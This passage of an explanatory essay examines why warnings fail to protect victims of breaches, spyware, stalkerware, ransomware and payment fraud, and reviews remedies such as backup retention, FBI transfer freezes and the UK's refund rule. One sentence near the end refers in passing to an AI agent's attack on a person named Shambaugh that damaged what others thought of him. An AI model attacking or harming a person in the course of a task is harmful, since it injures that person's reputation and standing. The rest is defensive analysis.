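In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) used the same complaints over a longer period and looked at what each law required. He compared each state that adopted a requirement with a weighted mix of states without it, choosing the weights so that the mix closely matched that state's identity theft rate before adoption. His estimate of the effect is the difference between their rates after adoption.

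| What the law requires | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Let consumers sue | −3.4% |
| Notify credit bureaus | −7.7% |
| Notify people within a fixed time | −9.3% |
| Notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Give notice when thieves could decrypt the encrypted data they took | −11.5% |
| Give notice even if the company thinks the risk is low | +4.9% |

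Kesari concludes that it helps to notify organisations with more expertise and resources than the average consumer. A regulator can investigate a company, and a credit bureau can watch for suspicious applications. The increase in the bottom row is surprising. One possible explanation is that people who receive many unimportant notices stop reading the important ones, much as security staff stop believing alarms. Another is that more notices lead people to report more theft even though theft hasn't increased, but Kesari finds little evidence for this.

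These differences are less certain than they look in the table. The effects varied a lot between states, with identity theft rising in some, and Kesari had few years of data from before the earliest laws. His method also can't show why a requirement worked. The finding that basic notification laws reduced reports by about 5% or 6% is more credible because two different methods produced it, though both relied on the same complaints.

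### Notices as pressure on companies

A breach notice might protect people even if everyone who receives it throws it away. Schneier argues that companies spend too little on security because other people bear much of the cost of a breach. A company that has to notify its customers pays for the letters and the call centre and suffers embarrassment, so it has more reason to prevent the next breach.

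There is little evidence that this pressure is strong. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which companies' share prices fell by 0.6% on the day they disclosed a privacy breach and soon recovered. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million after a breach of more than 47 million customer records, or less than $4 a record, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws.

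That last result is less damaging than it sounds, because companies have to report more of their breaches once a law takes effect, so the count of known breaches can stay level while the real number falls. Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft instead of breaches for this reason. Kesari is sceptical of reputational pressure and thinks the most effective requirements are the ones that help consumers limit the harm. But the largest effect in his table comes from the rule on encrypted data, which he classes as an incentive for better security.

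Companies therefore plausibly felt some pressure, which would help explain why identity theft fell even though so few consumers acted. That pressure mostly benefits people whose data is still safe with a company, because better security does very little for someone whose Social Security number a thief already has.

### Spyware alerts

Private firms sell governments software that can break into a phone and read almost everything on it. The owner usually can't tell, so a warning from the phone maker or messaging service may be the only sign. Google has warned users about government-backed attackers since 2012. In January 2025, WhatsApp said it had alerted roughly 90 people, including journalists, that attackers had targeted them with spyware from Paragon. TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* covers a large round of alerts from Apple in 2026.

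An alert from Apple means that someone may have tried to break into the recipient's device. It doesn't identify the attacker or show that the attack worked. iDrop News' *Apple Alerts Journalists and Activists to Mercenary Spyware Attacks* quotes Apple as saying it can't reveal what prompted the alert because this might help attackers avoid detection in future. The secrecy protects other users but leaves the recipient unsure what happened. According to Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024), only a forensic analysis can confirm that someone compromised a device.

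The recipient can still do several useful things. Apple recommends turning on Lockdown Mode, which disables some of the features that attackers use to deliver spyware. Ordinary phone calls and text messages still work. The Freedom of the Press Foundation suggests that Android users look into a similar feature called Advanced Protection. Recipients should keep their software up to date but shouldn't erase the phone before an expert has seen it, because erasing it can destroy the evidence.

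Some people can get expert help for free. Access Now, a digital rights group, runs a helpline that offers forensic analysis to civil society groups and human rights defenders. Amnesty International's Security Lab supports activists and journalists. A business executive or civil servant who receives the same alert may have to rely on an employer or pay a specialist.

In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device with Lockdown Mode turned on. This is encouraging, but Apple can only know about attacks that somebody has detected, and the best spyware is hard to detect. People who turn on Lockdown Mode are also probably more careful than others. There seems to be no public data on how many people turn it on after an alert, or how often attackers return to those who don't.

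None of these measures can recover what an attacker has already copied. A journalist whose phone was compromised can secure it, but the attacker may already have the names of confidential sources and years of their messages. Those sources are in danger even though they received no alert. Often the most valuable thing the journalist can do is warn them, preferably from a different device, so they can take their own precautions.

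Apple has also dealt with the problem that criminals can fake security warnings, which makes many of them less useful. Its alerts never ask the recipient to open a link, install anything or give a password. The recipient can ignore the message and sign in to their Apple account directly, where a genuine alert appears at the top of the page.

### Stalking software

Abusive partners sometimes use stalking software, or stalkerware, to secretly monitor someone's phone. Deleting it as soon as it is discovered can be dangerous for the survivor, because the abuser may notice that the information has stopped and realise that the survivor knows. An abuser who relies on surveillance to control someone may respond with threats or violence, or demand to see the phone. The abuser may also guess that the survivor is preparing to leave, and the period around a separation is one of the most dangerous in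 an abusive relationship.

Domestic violence advocates recommend making a safety plan before removing monitoring software from a phone. The plan covers where the survivor could go, whom they could call and what they will do if the abuser reacts badly. A survivor should look for help on a device the abuser has never been able to use, such as a trusted friend's phone or a library computer, because the abuser may see searches and calls made on the monitored phone. It's often safer to keep using that phone as usual for now. Leaving the software in place can also preserve evidence that a court may need. Some survivors will still decide to remove it immediately, and their judgement of how the abuser will react should count for a great deal because they know that person.

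Sam Havron, Diana Freed and their colleagues tried out a way to provide this help in New York City, which they describe in *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (2019). Trained technologists asked survivors about their concerns, checked their devices and accounts, and then talked through the options. Survivors could discuss safety with a professional from a support service before changing anything. For 23 of the 44 survivors, the consultations found security problems that might explain their concerns.

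Most of these problems involved access to online accounts, and relatively few involved possible spyware on the phone, so deleting a suspicious app would often have left the abuser with another way to watch. In a related study of 31 survivors, Freed and her colleagues found that many could not simply cut the abuser off, because they still shared things such as a phone plan or the care of children.

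The clinic studies show that trained people can find problems that survivors could not identify alone. They are weaker evidence that the consultations reduce abuse, because the researchers had no comparison group and did not measure abuse over time. A check that finds nothing also can't completely rule out surveillance. Still, it seems very likely that a survivor is safer making these decisions with an advocate than alone. Before offering to remove stalkerware, a security app should explain the danger of removing it and how to find help.

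### Why warned people do nothing

A warning can fail for several reasons, and the remedy for one may be useless for another.

| Why the person doesn't act | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing they can do would work | A thief has their date of birth | Banks and agencies stop accepting it as proof of identity |
| The action costs too much | Paying three bureaus for a freeze | A free or automatic freeze |
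| The action is dangerous | Deleting stalkerware at once | A safety plan made with an advocate |
| They don't know about the action | Thinking a credit freeze blocks a credit card | A notice that explains the freeze and how to place one |
| They don't trust the warning | Taking a breach notice for a scam | A safe way to check that it's genuine |

More education helps with the fourth row but does little for the first. It could make the third worse if it only told survivors to delete the software.

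Distrust and hopelessness are both common among people who don't act on breach notices, according to further results from the Identity Theft Resource Center's survey in Checkbook's *Don’t Ignore All Those Data Breach Notices Companies Send You* (2026). Among people who did nothing after a notice, 46% apparently felt that nothing they could do would help protect their data. Another 36% held back because they suspected a scam, though it's unclear from Checkbook's wording whether this is a share of everyone who got a notice or only of those who did nothing. Their suspicion was reasonable, because criminals do send fake notices. Checkbook advises confirming a notice through the company's official website.

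The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term *digital resignation* for the hopelessness of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel that they can't. In a 2015 survey of Americans by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper, 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. The survey suggests that many people who hand over their data dislike the trade and see no way to refuse it, although companies often argue that these customers must think it is worth it.

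Draper and Turow go further in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), arguing that companies encourage this feeling, for instance through jargon and privacy policies with misleading names. It's difficult to show that companies intend this, since a confusing policy may only reflect cautious lawyers. But whatever their intention, companies benefit when customers give up, so they have little reason to make their policies clearer.

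Resignation can also rest on an accurate belief. People are right to think they can't get a stolen Social Security number back, but they are wrong if they conclude that they can't stop a thief from borrowing with it, because a credit freeze blocks most attempts. Telling them again that their data has leaked will probably deepen their resignation, while helping them place a freeze might reduce it.

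The most reliable way to help may be to protect people without waiting for them to act. Kesari suggests that states try enrolling people in identity theft protection automatically. Credit bureaus could go further and keep every file frozen until its owner asks to open it. Suppose a freeze would prevent half of the identity theft that follows a breach. If 3% of people have one, freezes prevent 1.5% of that theft. If 90% have one because it is the default, freezes prevent 45%, even if nobody reads the notices.

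A default freeze would cause trouble for some honest borrowers. One person Zou and colleagues interviewed remembered being with her father when he wanted to buy something. He had to call TransUnion to lift his freeze, and he couldn't remember his numbers.

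## Find out how much of the damage can be undone

Freezing someone's credit after a thief has borrowed in their name doesn't cancel the loan. Once an attack has succeeded, how much the victim can recover depends mainly on what they lost.

| Kind of loss | Example | What the victim can get back | When detection still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Files that the owner has copied | The same files | While a clean copy exists |
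| Recoverable for a short time | A bank transfer to a thief | The same money | Usually for hours or a few days |
| Compensable | A lost home | Money towards another home | Until the deadline for a claim |
| Irreversible | A disclosed secret, a death, a permanent loss of political control | Nothing equivalent | Before the harm happens |

One attack can cause several of these losses. Suppose criminals break into a hospital's network, lock its appointment records, trick the accounts department into paying them and publish patients' notes. The hospital can restore the appointments from a backup, and it may get the money back if it calls the bank that afternoon, but nobody can make the notes secret again.

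Noticing an attack late is tolerable when the damage can be undone. Suppose an architect copies all her drawings on Sunday night, and on Monday a malicious program starts corrupting everything she saves. She loses a day's work if she notices on Tuesday and most of a week's if she notices on Friday, but either way she can restore years of drawings from the copy. If the attacker had instead published a client's secret on Monday, taking the page down quickly would limit how many people read it, but those who had already read it would still know the secret.

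The *recovery window* (W) is the time during which a loss can be reversed. Just as stopping an attack requires P > D + R, undoing one requires D + R < W, where R is now the time it takes to secure the backup copy or the transferred money. For data with a backup, W lasts as long as the owner keeps a clean copy. For a transfer, it lasts as long as the money stays somewhere a bank will freeze it. For a published secret, W is zero, so even instant detection comes too late to undo the loss.

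Compensation depends less on timing. An insurer or a court may pay a family the full value of their home years after they lost it, although the family can't use the money to get the same house back. A bank may reimburse a fraud victim even if nobody recovers the stolen money.

People can seldom be sure at the time that a loss of political control is permanent. Some military governments have handed power back after decades. But citizens normally reverse a bad decision through elections, courts, a free press, or soldiers and officials who refuse to obey. If someone captures all of these, citizens lose the means of recovery, so they can do far more if they understand the danger beforehand than if they understand it afterwards.

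### What makes a backup useful after an attack

An organisation that discovers an attack weeks late can still restore its records from a backup, provided the attacker hasn't reached the backup too. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, assumes that attackers will try to destroy backups and explains how to stop them.

Isolation means someone who controls the main network does not automatically control the backups. The NCSC suggests that a backup service should refuse any deletion request from the customer's accounts, even an administrator's, unless the customer confirms it through a separate channel agreed in advance. Staff also need a way in if the attacker has disabled all their accounts, such as a passphrase on paper that they can read out over the phone. The NCSC's *Offline backups in an online world* also recommends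 the 3-2-1 rule, which usually means three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site.

The safest copies are ones that nobody can alter or delete before a date set in advance. Some services offer a weaker protection called soft-delete, which hides a deleted copy but keeps it recoverable for a while. Suppose a service keeps deleted copies for 14 days and a company checks its backups on the first of each month. If an attacker deletes everything on the 2nd, the copies can't be recovered after the 16th, and the company finds out about two weeks later. An immediate alert would solve this, if it reached someone without passing through the hacked network. An attacker can also make encrypted copies useless by deleting the key that unlocks them, so the NCSC suggests keeping a master key on paper in a safe.

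Staff should also practise restoring the data. A copy may be corrupt or lack the one database that everything else depends on, and even a perfect copy takes time to transfer. Moving 50 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than four and a half days. A hospital that learns this from a test can buy a faster connection or prepare a fallback.

At least one copy also has to be older than the intrusion. Suppose a spy's program enters a company's network on day 0, and the company discovers it on day 122, the median delay that Mandiant found for espionage. If the company backs up its data every night and keeps each copy for 30 days, its oldest copy dates from day 92. Every copy may therefore contain the spy's program, and restoring one could let the spy back in. The last clean copy expired around day 30, about three months before the discovery.

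The NCSC gives the example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly backups for a year. The monthly backups would have helped this company, but they would not have helped one that took 400 days to find the intruder.

| How long the intruder was inside | Daily copies kept for 30 days | With monthly copies kept for a year as well |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Clean copy, about 15 days old | Clean copy, about 15 days old |
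| 122 days | No clean copy | Clean copy, four to five months old |
| 400 days | No clean copy | No clean copy |

If the company goes back to a copy from five months ago, it can still keep work done since then. It can rebuild its programs and settings from the old copy, then bring across recent documents after checking them. This is harder if the intruder has quietly changed the documents, for instance by altering suppliers' bank details, because staff then have to compare recent records with the old ones. Keeping twelve monthly copies on top of thirty daily ones increases the storage needed by at most 40%, a small expense compared with having no clean copy.

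A capable adversary can plan around the backup schedule. An intruder who knows that the company keeps backups for 30 days can wait 31 days before locking its files. If the system instead keeps the latest 30 copies, whatever their age, the intruder can run 30 backups of corrupted data in one afternoon and replace all the good ones. The NCSC therefore recommends keeping each copy for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number of copies.

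### Ransomware groups now attack recovery

A victim who can restore its files has much less reason to pay a ransom. Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware groups shifted their main aim from stealing data to "recovery denial", which means destroying the victim's ability to restore its systems. They attacked three things:

- **Backups.** Attackers deleted copies from cloud storage.
- **Identity services**, which check who may log in. Attackers exploited badly configured settings to create administrator accounts that keep working after the company changes its passwords.
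- **Virtualisation systems**, which let one physical machine run many virtual computers. By encrypting the storage underneath, attackers stopped all the virtual computers at once, and security software running inside them could not prevent it.

The attack on identity services can prevent a company from recovering even if its backups are intact. Staff may be unable to log in to start the restoration, or they may restore everything and find that the attacker still has an administrator account. Kutscher describes the resulting choice as "pay or rebuild". He advises companies to separate their backups from the login system they use for everything else.

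The groups he names use the Akira and Qilin ransomware, the first two on the FBI's list of the variants victims reported most in 2025, so recovery denial probably isn't confined to a few obscure criminals. But Mandiant probably sees the worst cases, since a company that restores its files in a day has less need to hire investigators. Its evidence therefore can't show how often these attacks on recovery succeed.

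The tactic also gives defenders a chance to detect the attack earlier. Criminals who want to prevent recovery have to reach the backups before they lock the files, because locking the files reveals the attack. An alert about a mass deletion of backups may therefore be the last useful warning, and the company should treat it as the start of the main attack.

### How the FBI freezes stolen transfers

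A thief who receives a bank transfer usually tries to move the money on at once. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, tries to have the account frozen first. The bureau calls this process the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. As the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* and the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* explain, it works roughly like this:

1. The victim asks the bank that sent the money to recall it. They also ask for a "hold harmless" letter, which protects the receiving bank if returning the money turns out to be a mistake.
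2. The victim files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, giving the account details, date and amount.
3. The Recovery Asset Team checks that the complaint is complete and meets its criteria.
4. If the money went to an American bank, the team asks a contact there to freeze the account. If the thief has already moved the money and the team knows where, it asks for a freeze there too.
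5. If the money went abroad, the team alerts the FBI's office for that country and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN asks its foreign counterpart to help stop the money.
6. A bank returns the frozen money, or the government goes to court to recover it.

FinCEN (2026) says it is most likely to recover stolen money if the victim reports the transfer within 72 hours. Delay is risky even within that period, because thieves can move money in minutes.

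Much of this depends on banks agreeing to help. Carrick reports in *Banks Scaling Back Voluntary Account Freezes, FBI Official Says* that in 2023 an FBI official attributed 70% of the previous year's recoveries from domestic fraud to voluntary account freezes. The official also said banks had become more likely to give agents only seven days to get a warrant. The law may require such a limit, since a long freeze without a warrant can be an unconstitutional seizure.

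A request from the FBI can succeed where the victim's request fails. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a criminal impersonating their lawyers. They discovered the fraud and told their bank, and their real lawyers tried to contact the receiving bank, but neither succeeded. When the FBI asked for a freeze, the receiving bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

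The FBI's figures for 2025 look encouraging. The attempted theft for transfers abroad is the total minus the domestic amount.

| Where the money went | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American accounts | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Accounts abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

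But people reported about $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI that year, and the frozen money equals about 3% of that. The team started the process for roughly one complaint in 260. The average attempted theft in those cases was about $298,000, compared with an average loss of about $20,700 across all complaints.

The team selects cases partly by whether a freeze is possible. It needs a complete complaint, an identifiable account, and money that can still be stopped. More than half of all reported losses, about $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency, and a bank can't recall a cryptocurrency payment. The FBI mentions thresholds but doesn't state them. For transfers abroad, the title insurers' association ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud* (2019) listed a minimum of $50,000 and a limit of 72 hours, though these may have changed. The 58% therefore fairly measures how the process performs on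 the cases it accepts, but it greatly overstates the chances of someone who discovers a fraud after a month.

The domestic rate has also fallen, from 73% in FBI figures for 2022 to 61% in 2025. The team froze more money in 2025, but the amount thieves tried to steal in these cases grew faster. The total rates are harder to compare because, according to the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*, the team took over handling transfers from American accounts to foreign ones in April 2024. Banks' growing caution about voluntary freezes may have contributed to the fall, as may the rise in account takeovers, in which thieves scatter the money across many accounts.

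### Frozen money is not yet returned money

FinCEN publishes figures on how much money transferred abroad is frozen and returned to victims. In the 2025 financial year victims reported $362.6 million to its programme, and its partners froze $182.2 million of this. Victims got back $95.5 million of the frozen money that year, or about 26 cents for every dollar reported, and may still get back more of it. Since 2015 the programme has returned about 56% of what it froze.

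Returning stolen money can take a court case even if nobody has spent it. In 2025 a scammer posing as a contractor's employee diverted $6.7 million from the City of Portland, Oregon. The money was still in the receiving account, which a bank had frozen after an earlier victim in Missouri complained. *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2025) describes how officials obtained a warrant to seize the money, then asked a court for legal ownership so that they could return it.

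A workers' union in Massachusetts had to wait much longer. According to the Department of Justice, a false email led the union to send $6.4 million to the wrong account in January 2023, and the government went to court for the money in June 2024. *United States Secures Forfeiture of Over $5 Million Traceable to Business Email* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2025) announced a final order covering $5.3 million, more than two years after the theft. An organisation that needed the money to pay wages could have failed while waiting.

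Criminals also exploit victims' hopes of recovery. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints in 2025 about fake recovery services, with losses of about $1.4 billion. Some of these fraudsters posed as staff of the FBI's complaint centre.

### Delay or divide actions that nobody can reverse

When a loss is hard to reverse, a defender can sometimes delay the moment it becomes final. Singapore's large retail banks began doing this on 15 October 2025. According to OCBC's *Safety and Security*, if transfers within 24 hours would take more than half the money from an account holding at least S$50,000, the bank rejects them or holds them for 24 hours so that the customer has time to cancel.

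Suppose a thief gains control of an account holding S$100,000. Without the rule, they could empty it in a minute. The rule makes the bank hold or reject an attempt to take everything, but a thief who knows this can take 49% on the first day and 49% of the remainder on the second. By the third day the balance is below S$50,000 and the rule no longer applies, so the thief can take the rest. However, a customer who notices after one day has lost S$49,000 instead of S$100,000. A fixed daily limit on transfers works the same way, and it would slow this thief further if it also applied to small balances.

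A hold does much less for customers who still believe the scammer, because they don't want to cancel. Singapore's authorities can go further in these cases. They can issue orders that suspend a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit for up to 30 days, while leaving them money for daily living (NTU, 2025). They can extend an order up to five times, for about six months in all. This may be the only way to protect someone's savings, but it overrides an adult's decisions about their own money, and it would be a serious injustice if the authorities were wrong about the scam.

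The 24-hour rule also inconveniences honest customers. The Association of Banks in Singapore warned them to expect delays to legitimate payments in *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025 to better protect* (2025), and OCBC doesn't let them opt out. Fintech News Singapore reports that the rule applies even when people move money to their own account at another bank, because the banks can't verify who owns it. In *Banks launch enhanced safeguards to better protect accounts from scammers*, the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners relays the advice to plan share purchases in advance, since a late payment may lead to fees.

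Suppose 1,000 transfers trigger a one-day hold, and ten of them are thefts of S$60,000 each. If customers cancel half the thefts in time, the holds save S$300,000. The other 990 transfers are honest, so the rule is worthwhile if a day's delay costs less than about S$300 on average. It probably does for most people, but someone who loses a house purchase because of the delay may lose far more.

A bank could spare that buyer by letting customers approve a large payment in advance. The approval would have to take a day to come into force, or a thief who controlled the account could approve a payment and make it a minute later.

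A short hold that ends automatically also does less harm than an open-ended freeze. Carrick describes a US regulator's finding that the bank Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts without adequate cause, for two weeks on average. Someone who can't reach their wages for two weeks may miss the rent.

Limits can protect secrets as well as money. Suppose a clinic holds 100,000 patient records and lets each staff account open no more than 200 a day. An intruder who takes over one account and goes unnoticed for 14 days can read at most 2,800 records. That loss of privacy can't be undone, but the limit keeps the other 97,200 records private. It also slows legitimate work, since a researcher who needs all the records for a study has to wait for a second person to approve the access.

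Some countries slow down political decisions for the same reason. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so voters can stop a change they might not be able to reverse later. The rule can also delay a good amendment by years.

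## Bring in others when the victim cannot act alone

Singapore's 24-hour hold protects customers because the bank can stop a payment that they can't. Attacks often use a system that someone else controls, so a victim who understands the attack may still depend on others to end it. A fraud victim needs the thief's bank to freeze the thief's account, and someone whose picture appears on a website needs the site's owner to delete the page. A court can order the bank or the site's owner to act, and the police can arrest the thief.

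These organisations have to learn of the attack in time, and they need the power to interrupt it and a reason to do so. They often lack a reason because the victim bears the loss. A bank that lets a criminal open an account, for example, may lose nothing when the criminal uses it to receive stolen money. Two recent laws give organisations a reason to act: a British rule makes payment firms refund the victims of certain frauds, and an American one lets the government fine websites that don't remove intimate images.

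### The UK's refund rule

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The victim might be buying a car that doesn't exist, or moving savings to a "safe" account that belongs to the criminal. According to Mondaq's *APP Fraud*, the criminal then usually splits the money into smaller payments and moves it on, often abroad, which makes it difficult and expensive to trace.

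Many British banks began refunding victims in 2019 under a voluntary code. Since 7 October 2024, refunds have been compulsory for all payment firms on these terms:

- The rule covers transfers between UK accounts through Faster Payments, the system for near-instant transfers, and CHAPS, which handles large ones. It protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities.
- It leaves out card payments, transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. It also leaves out ordinary disputes with a seller, such as a complaint about faulty goods.
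- Victims can claim up to £85,000, and the sending firm may deduct up to £100.
- The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half.
- The sending firm has five business days to pay, or up to 35 if it needs more information.

A customer who sends £10,000 to a criminal can therefore get it all back, with each firm paying £5,000. Someone who loses £200,000 can count on only £85,000. Unlike a freeze on a stolen transfer, the refund doesn't depend on anyone intercepting the money.

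The sending firm can refuse a refund if the customer showed gross negligence, which means much more than ordinary carelessness. The negligence must consist of ignoring a clear warning, reporting the fraud late, withholding information the firm reasonably asked for, or refusing to involve the police. Firms can't use this exception against customers whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

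### Fraud losses after the rule

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, hired Frontier Economics to measure its effects. The resulting *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) uses data from firms that handle about 95% of Faster Payments. It compares scams from April to December 2023, before the regulator settled the final terms, with scams from the rule's first year. It leaves out the nine months in between, when firms were already preparing for the rule.

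They dated each scam by when the victim paid, and counted it only if the victim reported it within six months, because older scams would otherwise have had longer to come to light. They also adjusted for a peak in losses every summer. Losses fell by £6.1 million a month (21%), or about £73 million a year. People were sending more money over the same period, so losses per million pounds sent fell more steeply, from £181 to £116.

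The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare against. Fraud might have grown without the rule, in which case it prevented more than £73 million of fraud. But other measures may also have reduced fraud, such as an October 2024 law that gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments.

Differences between firms provide some evidence that the rule mattered. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to their payments, cut their rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least changed by no more than 23%, and some did not improve at all. This is what we'd expect if the new liability put the most pressure on the worst firms. However, firms with unusually bad figures in one period often do better in the next anyway, because the bad figures were partly due to chance.

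The banks' trade body, UK Finance, found that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It dates each scam to when the firm closes the claim, which can be more than a year after an investment fraud. Late reporting explains part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Even excluding investment scams, UK Finance's figures were 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier.

More recent figures are also discouraging. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports that losses rose 22% on a year earlier to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while cases rose 25%. Nearly seven in ten cases were purchase scams. Victims tend to notice these quickly because the goods never arrive, so most of them must have happened well after the rule began.

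The true fall may also be slightly smaller than 21%. Frontier Economics finished collecting data in February 2026, so victims of the last scams in the sample, from September 2025, had less than six months to report them. There was probably still a fall in the first year, but it may not have lasted.

### Why the regulator reports 88%

Frontier Economics found that firms refunded 65% of losses after the rule, up from 54% before it. The Payment Systems Regulator (2025) reported 88%, from its public dashboard. The figures differ because the 65% is a share of all confirmed APP losses that victims claimed for, including amounts above the limit and some payments that the rule doesn't cover, while the 88% is a share of only those claims that a firm has accepted as at least partly refundable.

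Suppose victims claim £100 million, and firms accept claims worth £74 million and pay out £65 million. Victims as a group have got back 65% of their money, but firms have refunded 88% of the value of the claims they accepted. The Payment Systems Regulator has since given a higher figure, 97%, for claims within the rule's scope. The higher figures help show whether firms are obeying the rule, but the 65% is a better guide for someone who has just lost money and doesn't know whether the rule covers them.

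How much victims get back also depends on their bank. Former members of the voluntary code refunded 73% of losses and other firms 35%, with individual firms ranging from 21% to 94%. Some of this variation comes from how firms record claims and how many of their customers buy cryptocurrency. But firms also interpret the rule differently. One consumer group described two cases with the same facts in which one bank paid within five days and the other refused.

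These percentages exclude people who never ask for a refund. In the regulator's survey, 49% of victims had not tried to get one, and 71% did not know about the rule that gave them recourse. Banks could help many of these people at almost no cost by telling every victim how to claim.

### How liability leads to prevention

Criminals need accounts to receive stolen money, and often use "mule" accounts in other people's names. A victim sees only their own payment, while the receiving bank may see a new account collect money from a dozen strangers and send it on within minutes. The bank is therefore much better placed to spot the fraud, but under the voluntary code it generally paid none of the refund.

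Suppose a check on incoming payments costs the receiving bank £1 million a year and prevents £4 million in refunds. Before the rule, the check would have saved only other people's money, but now it saves the bank £2 million of its own. The equal split can still discourage worthwhile checks. If the check cost £3 million, it would prevent more in refunds than it cost, but neither bank would save enough to pay for it alone. The split also halves what a sending bank saves by stopping a fraudulent payment, if that bank used to refund its customers in full.

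The firms' own accounts mostly fit this reasoning. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code expected its losses to rise to between £15 million and £20 million a year. After a review led by its chief executive, it gained the ability to hold suspicious payments while staff investigated. It told Frontier Economics that the financial risk was "the main driver behind the investment", and its losses were about 50% below the forecast. A large bank that already refunded victims said it had planned its checks on outgoing payments regardless of the rule, but that the rule strengthened the case for monitoring incoming ones.

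Firms can also correct a victim's false belief before the payment goes through. Some now have specialist staff who phone customers to persuade them that they are dealing with a criminal. This can take several calls, some of them hours long. One bank's app now shows whether the bank is really calling the customer. The bank says this feature and new detection rules helped cut reported scams in which criminals posed as the bank by more than 70%. These measures protect customers whose judgement has failed or who could not otherwise check who is calling.

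Apart from refunds, the rule costs firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves the net benefit of £17 million to £29 million that the regulator quotes. That calculation leaves out the distress people avoid when a scam fails, as well as fraud that moved elsewhere. Consumers' losses from scams that sent money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the financial benefit would disappear. The evaluators could not tell how much of it the rule caused.

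### Do refunds make people careless?

Critics in the payments industry say the rule compensates victims without stopping the fraud. Silvija Krupena of the consultancy RedCompass Labs argues in Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (2026) that criminals still keep the money while banks absorb the cost. She is right that a refund takes nothing from the criminal, so it reduces fraud only if the cost pushes firms to prevent it. Firms seem to have done so in the rule's first year.

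Banks also object that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. According to UK Finance, 58% of APP cases in the first half of 2026 started online and 16% through phone networks. Banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but the argument for making a receiving bank liable applies equally to a platform that could have rejected the criminal's advert.

Krupena also warns that customers may become less vigilant. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss. One bank told the evaluators that people would no longer bother to check before buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook.

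Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become more careless. The share of claims from people who had claimed before was rising, but the rise began before the rule and did not speed up afterwards. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution. Many people are unlikely to have changed their behaviour because of the rule, since only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of it. Fraud also does harm that getting the money back doesn't undo, and 85% of the victims surveyed reported some long-term effect, such as trusting other people less.

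This evidence can't rule out a small effect. The evaluators had no rejection figures from before the rule, and most large firms hardly ever use the exception, so a low rejection rate is weak evidence of how careful customers are. People who had received a refund before were also more likely to expect one (53%) than people who had never been victims (25%). Purchase scams, where carelessness seems most likely, rose by more than 10%. But some firms reported that criminals had switched to smaller payments to avoid the new checks, which would explain at least part of the rise.

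A different worry is that people will invent scams to claim refunds. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 a quarter to 2,600, though the increase came from a few firms. The cases firms confirmed made up only 0.5% of claims by value.

### Removing intimate images

The US Take It Down Act covers intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host material from their users have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains that the request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the person did not consent.

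Someone who finds a fake nude picture of themselves knows it's fake, but other people may not. The law defines a "digital forgery" as an image that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from a real one, so an employer or classmate who sees the picture may well believe it. Even viewers who know the truth can use it to humiliate the person, and a public denial may draw more attention to it. As with the AI agent's attack on Shambaugh, the harm depends on what other people see and think, but here the victim can ask for the picture to be removed instead of trying to persuade everyone who sees it.

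A platform that ignores a takedown request risks a fine of up to $53,088 per violation from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If handling a request costs $50, complying is cheaper whenever the chance of a maximum fine is above about 0.1%. The victim can't impose the fine, but the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells people to complain to the agency if 48 hours pass without a result. The FTC (2026) suggests that platforms number each request so that people can track it, which would also leave a record of missed deadlines.

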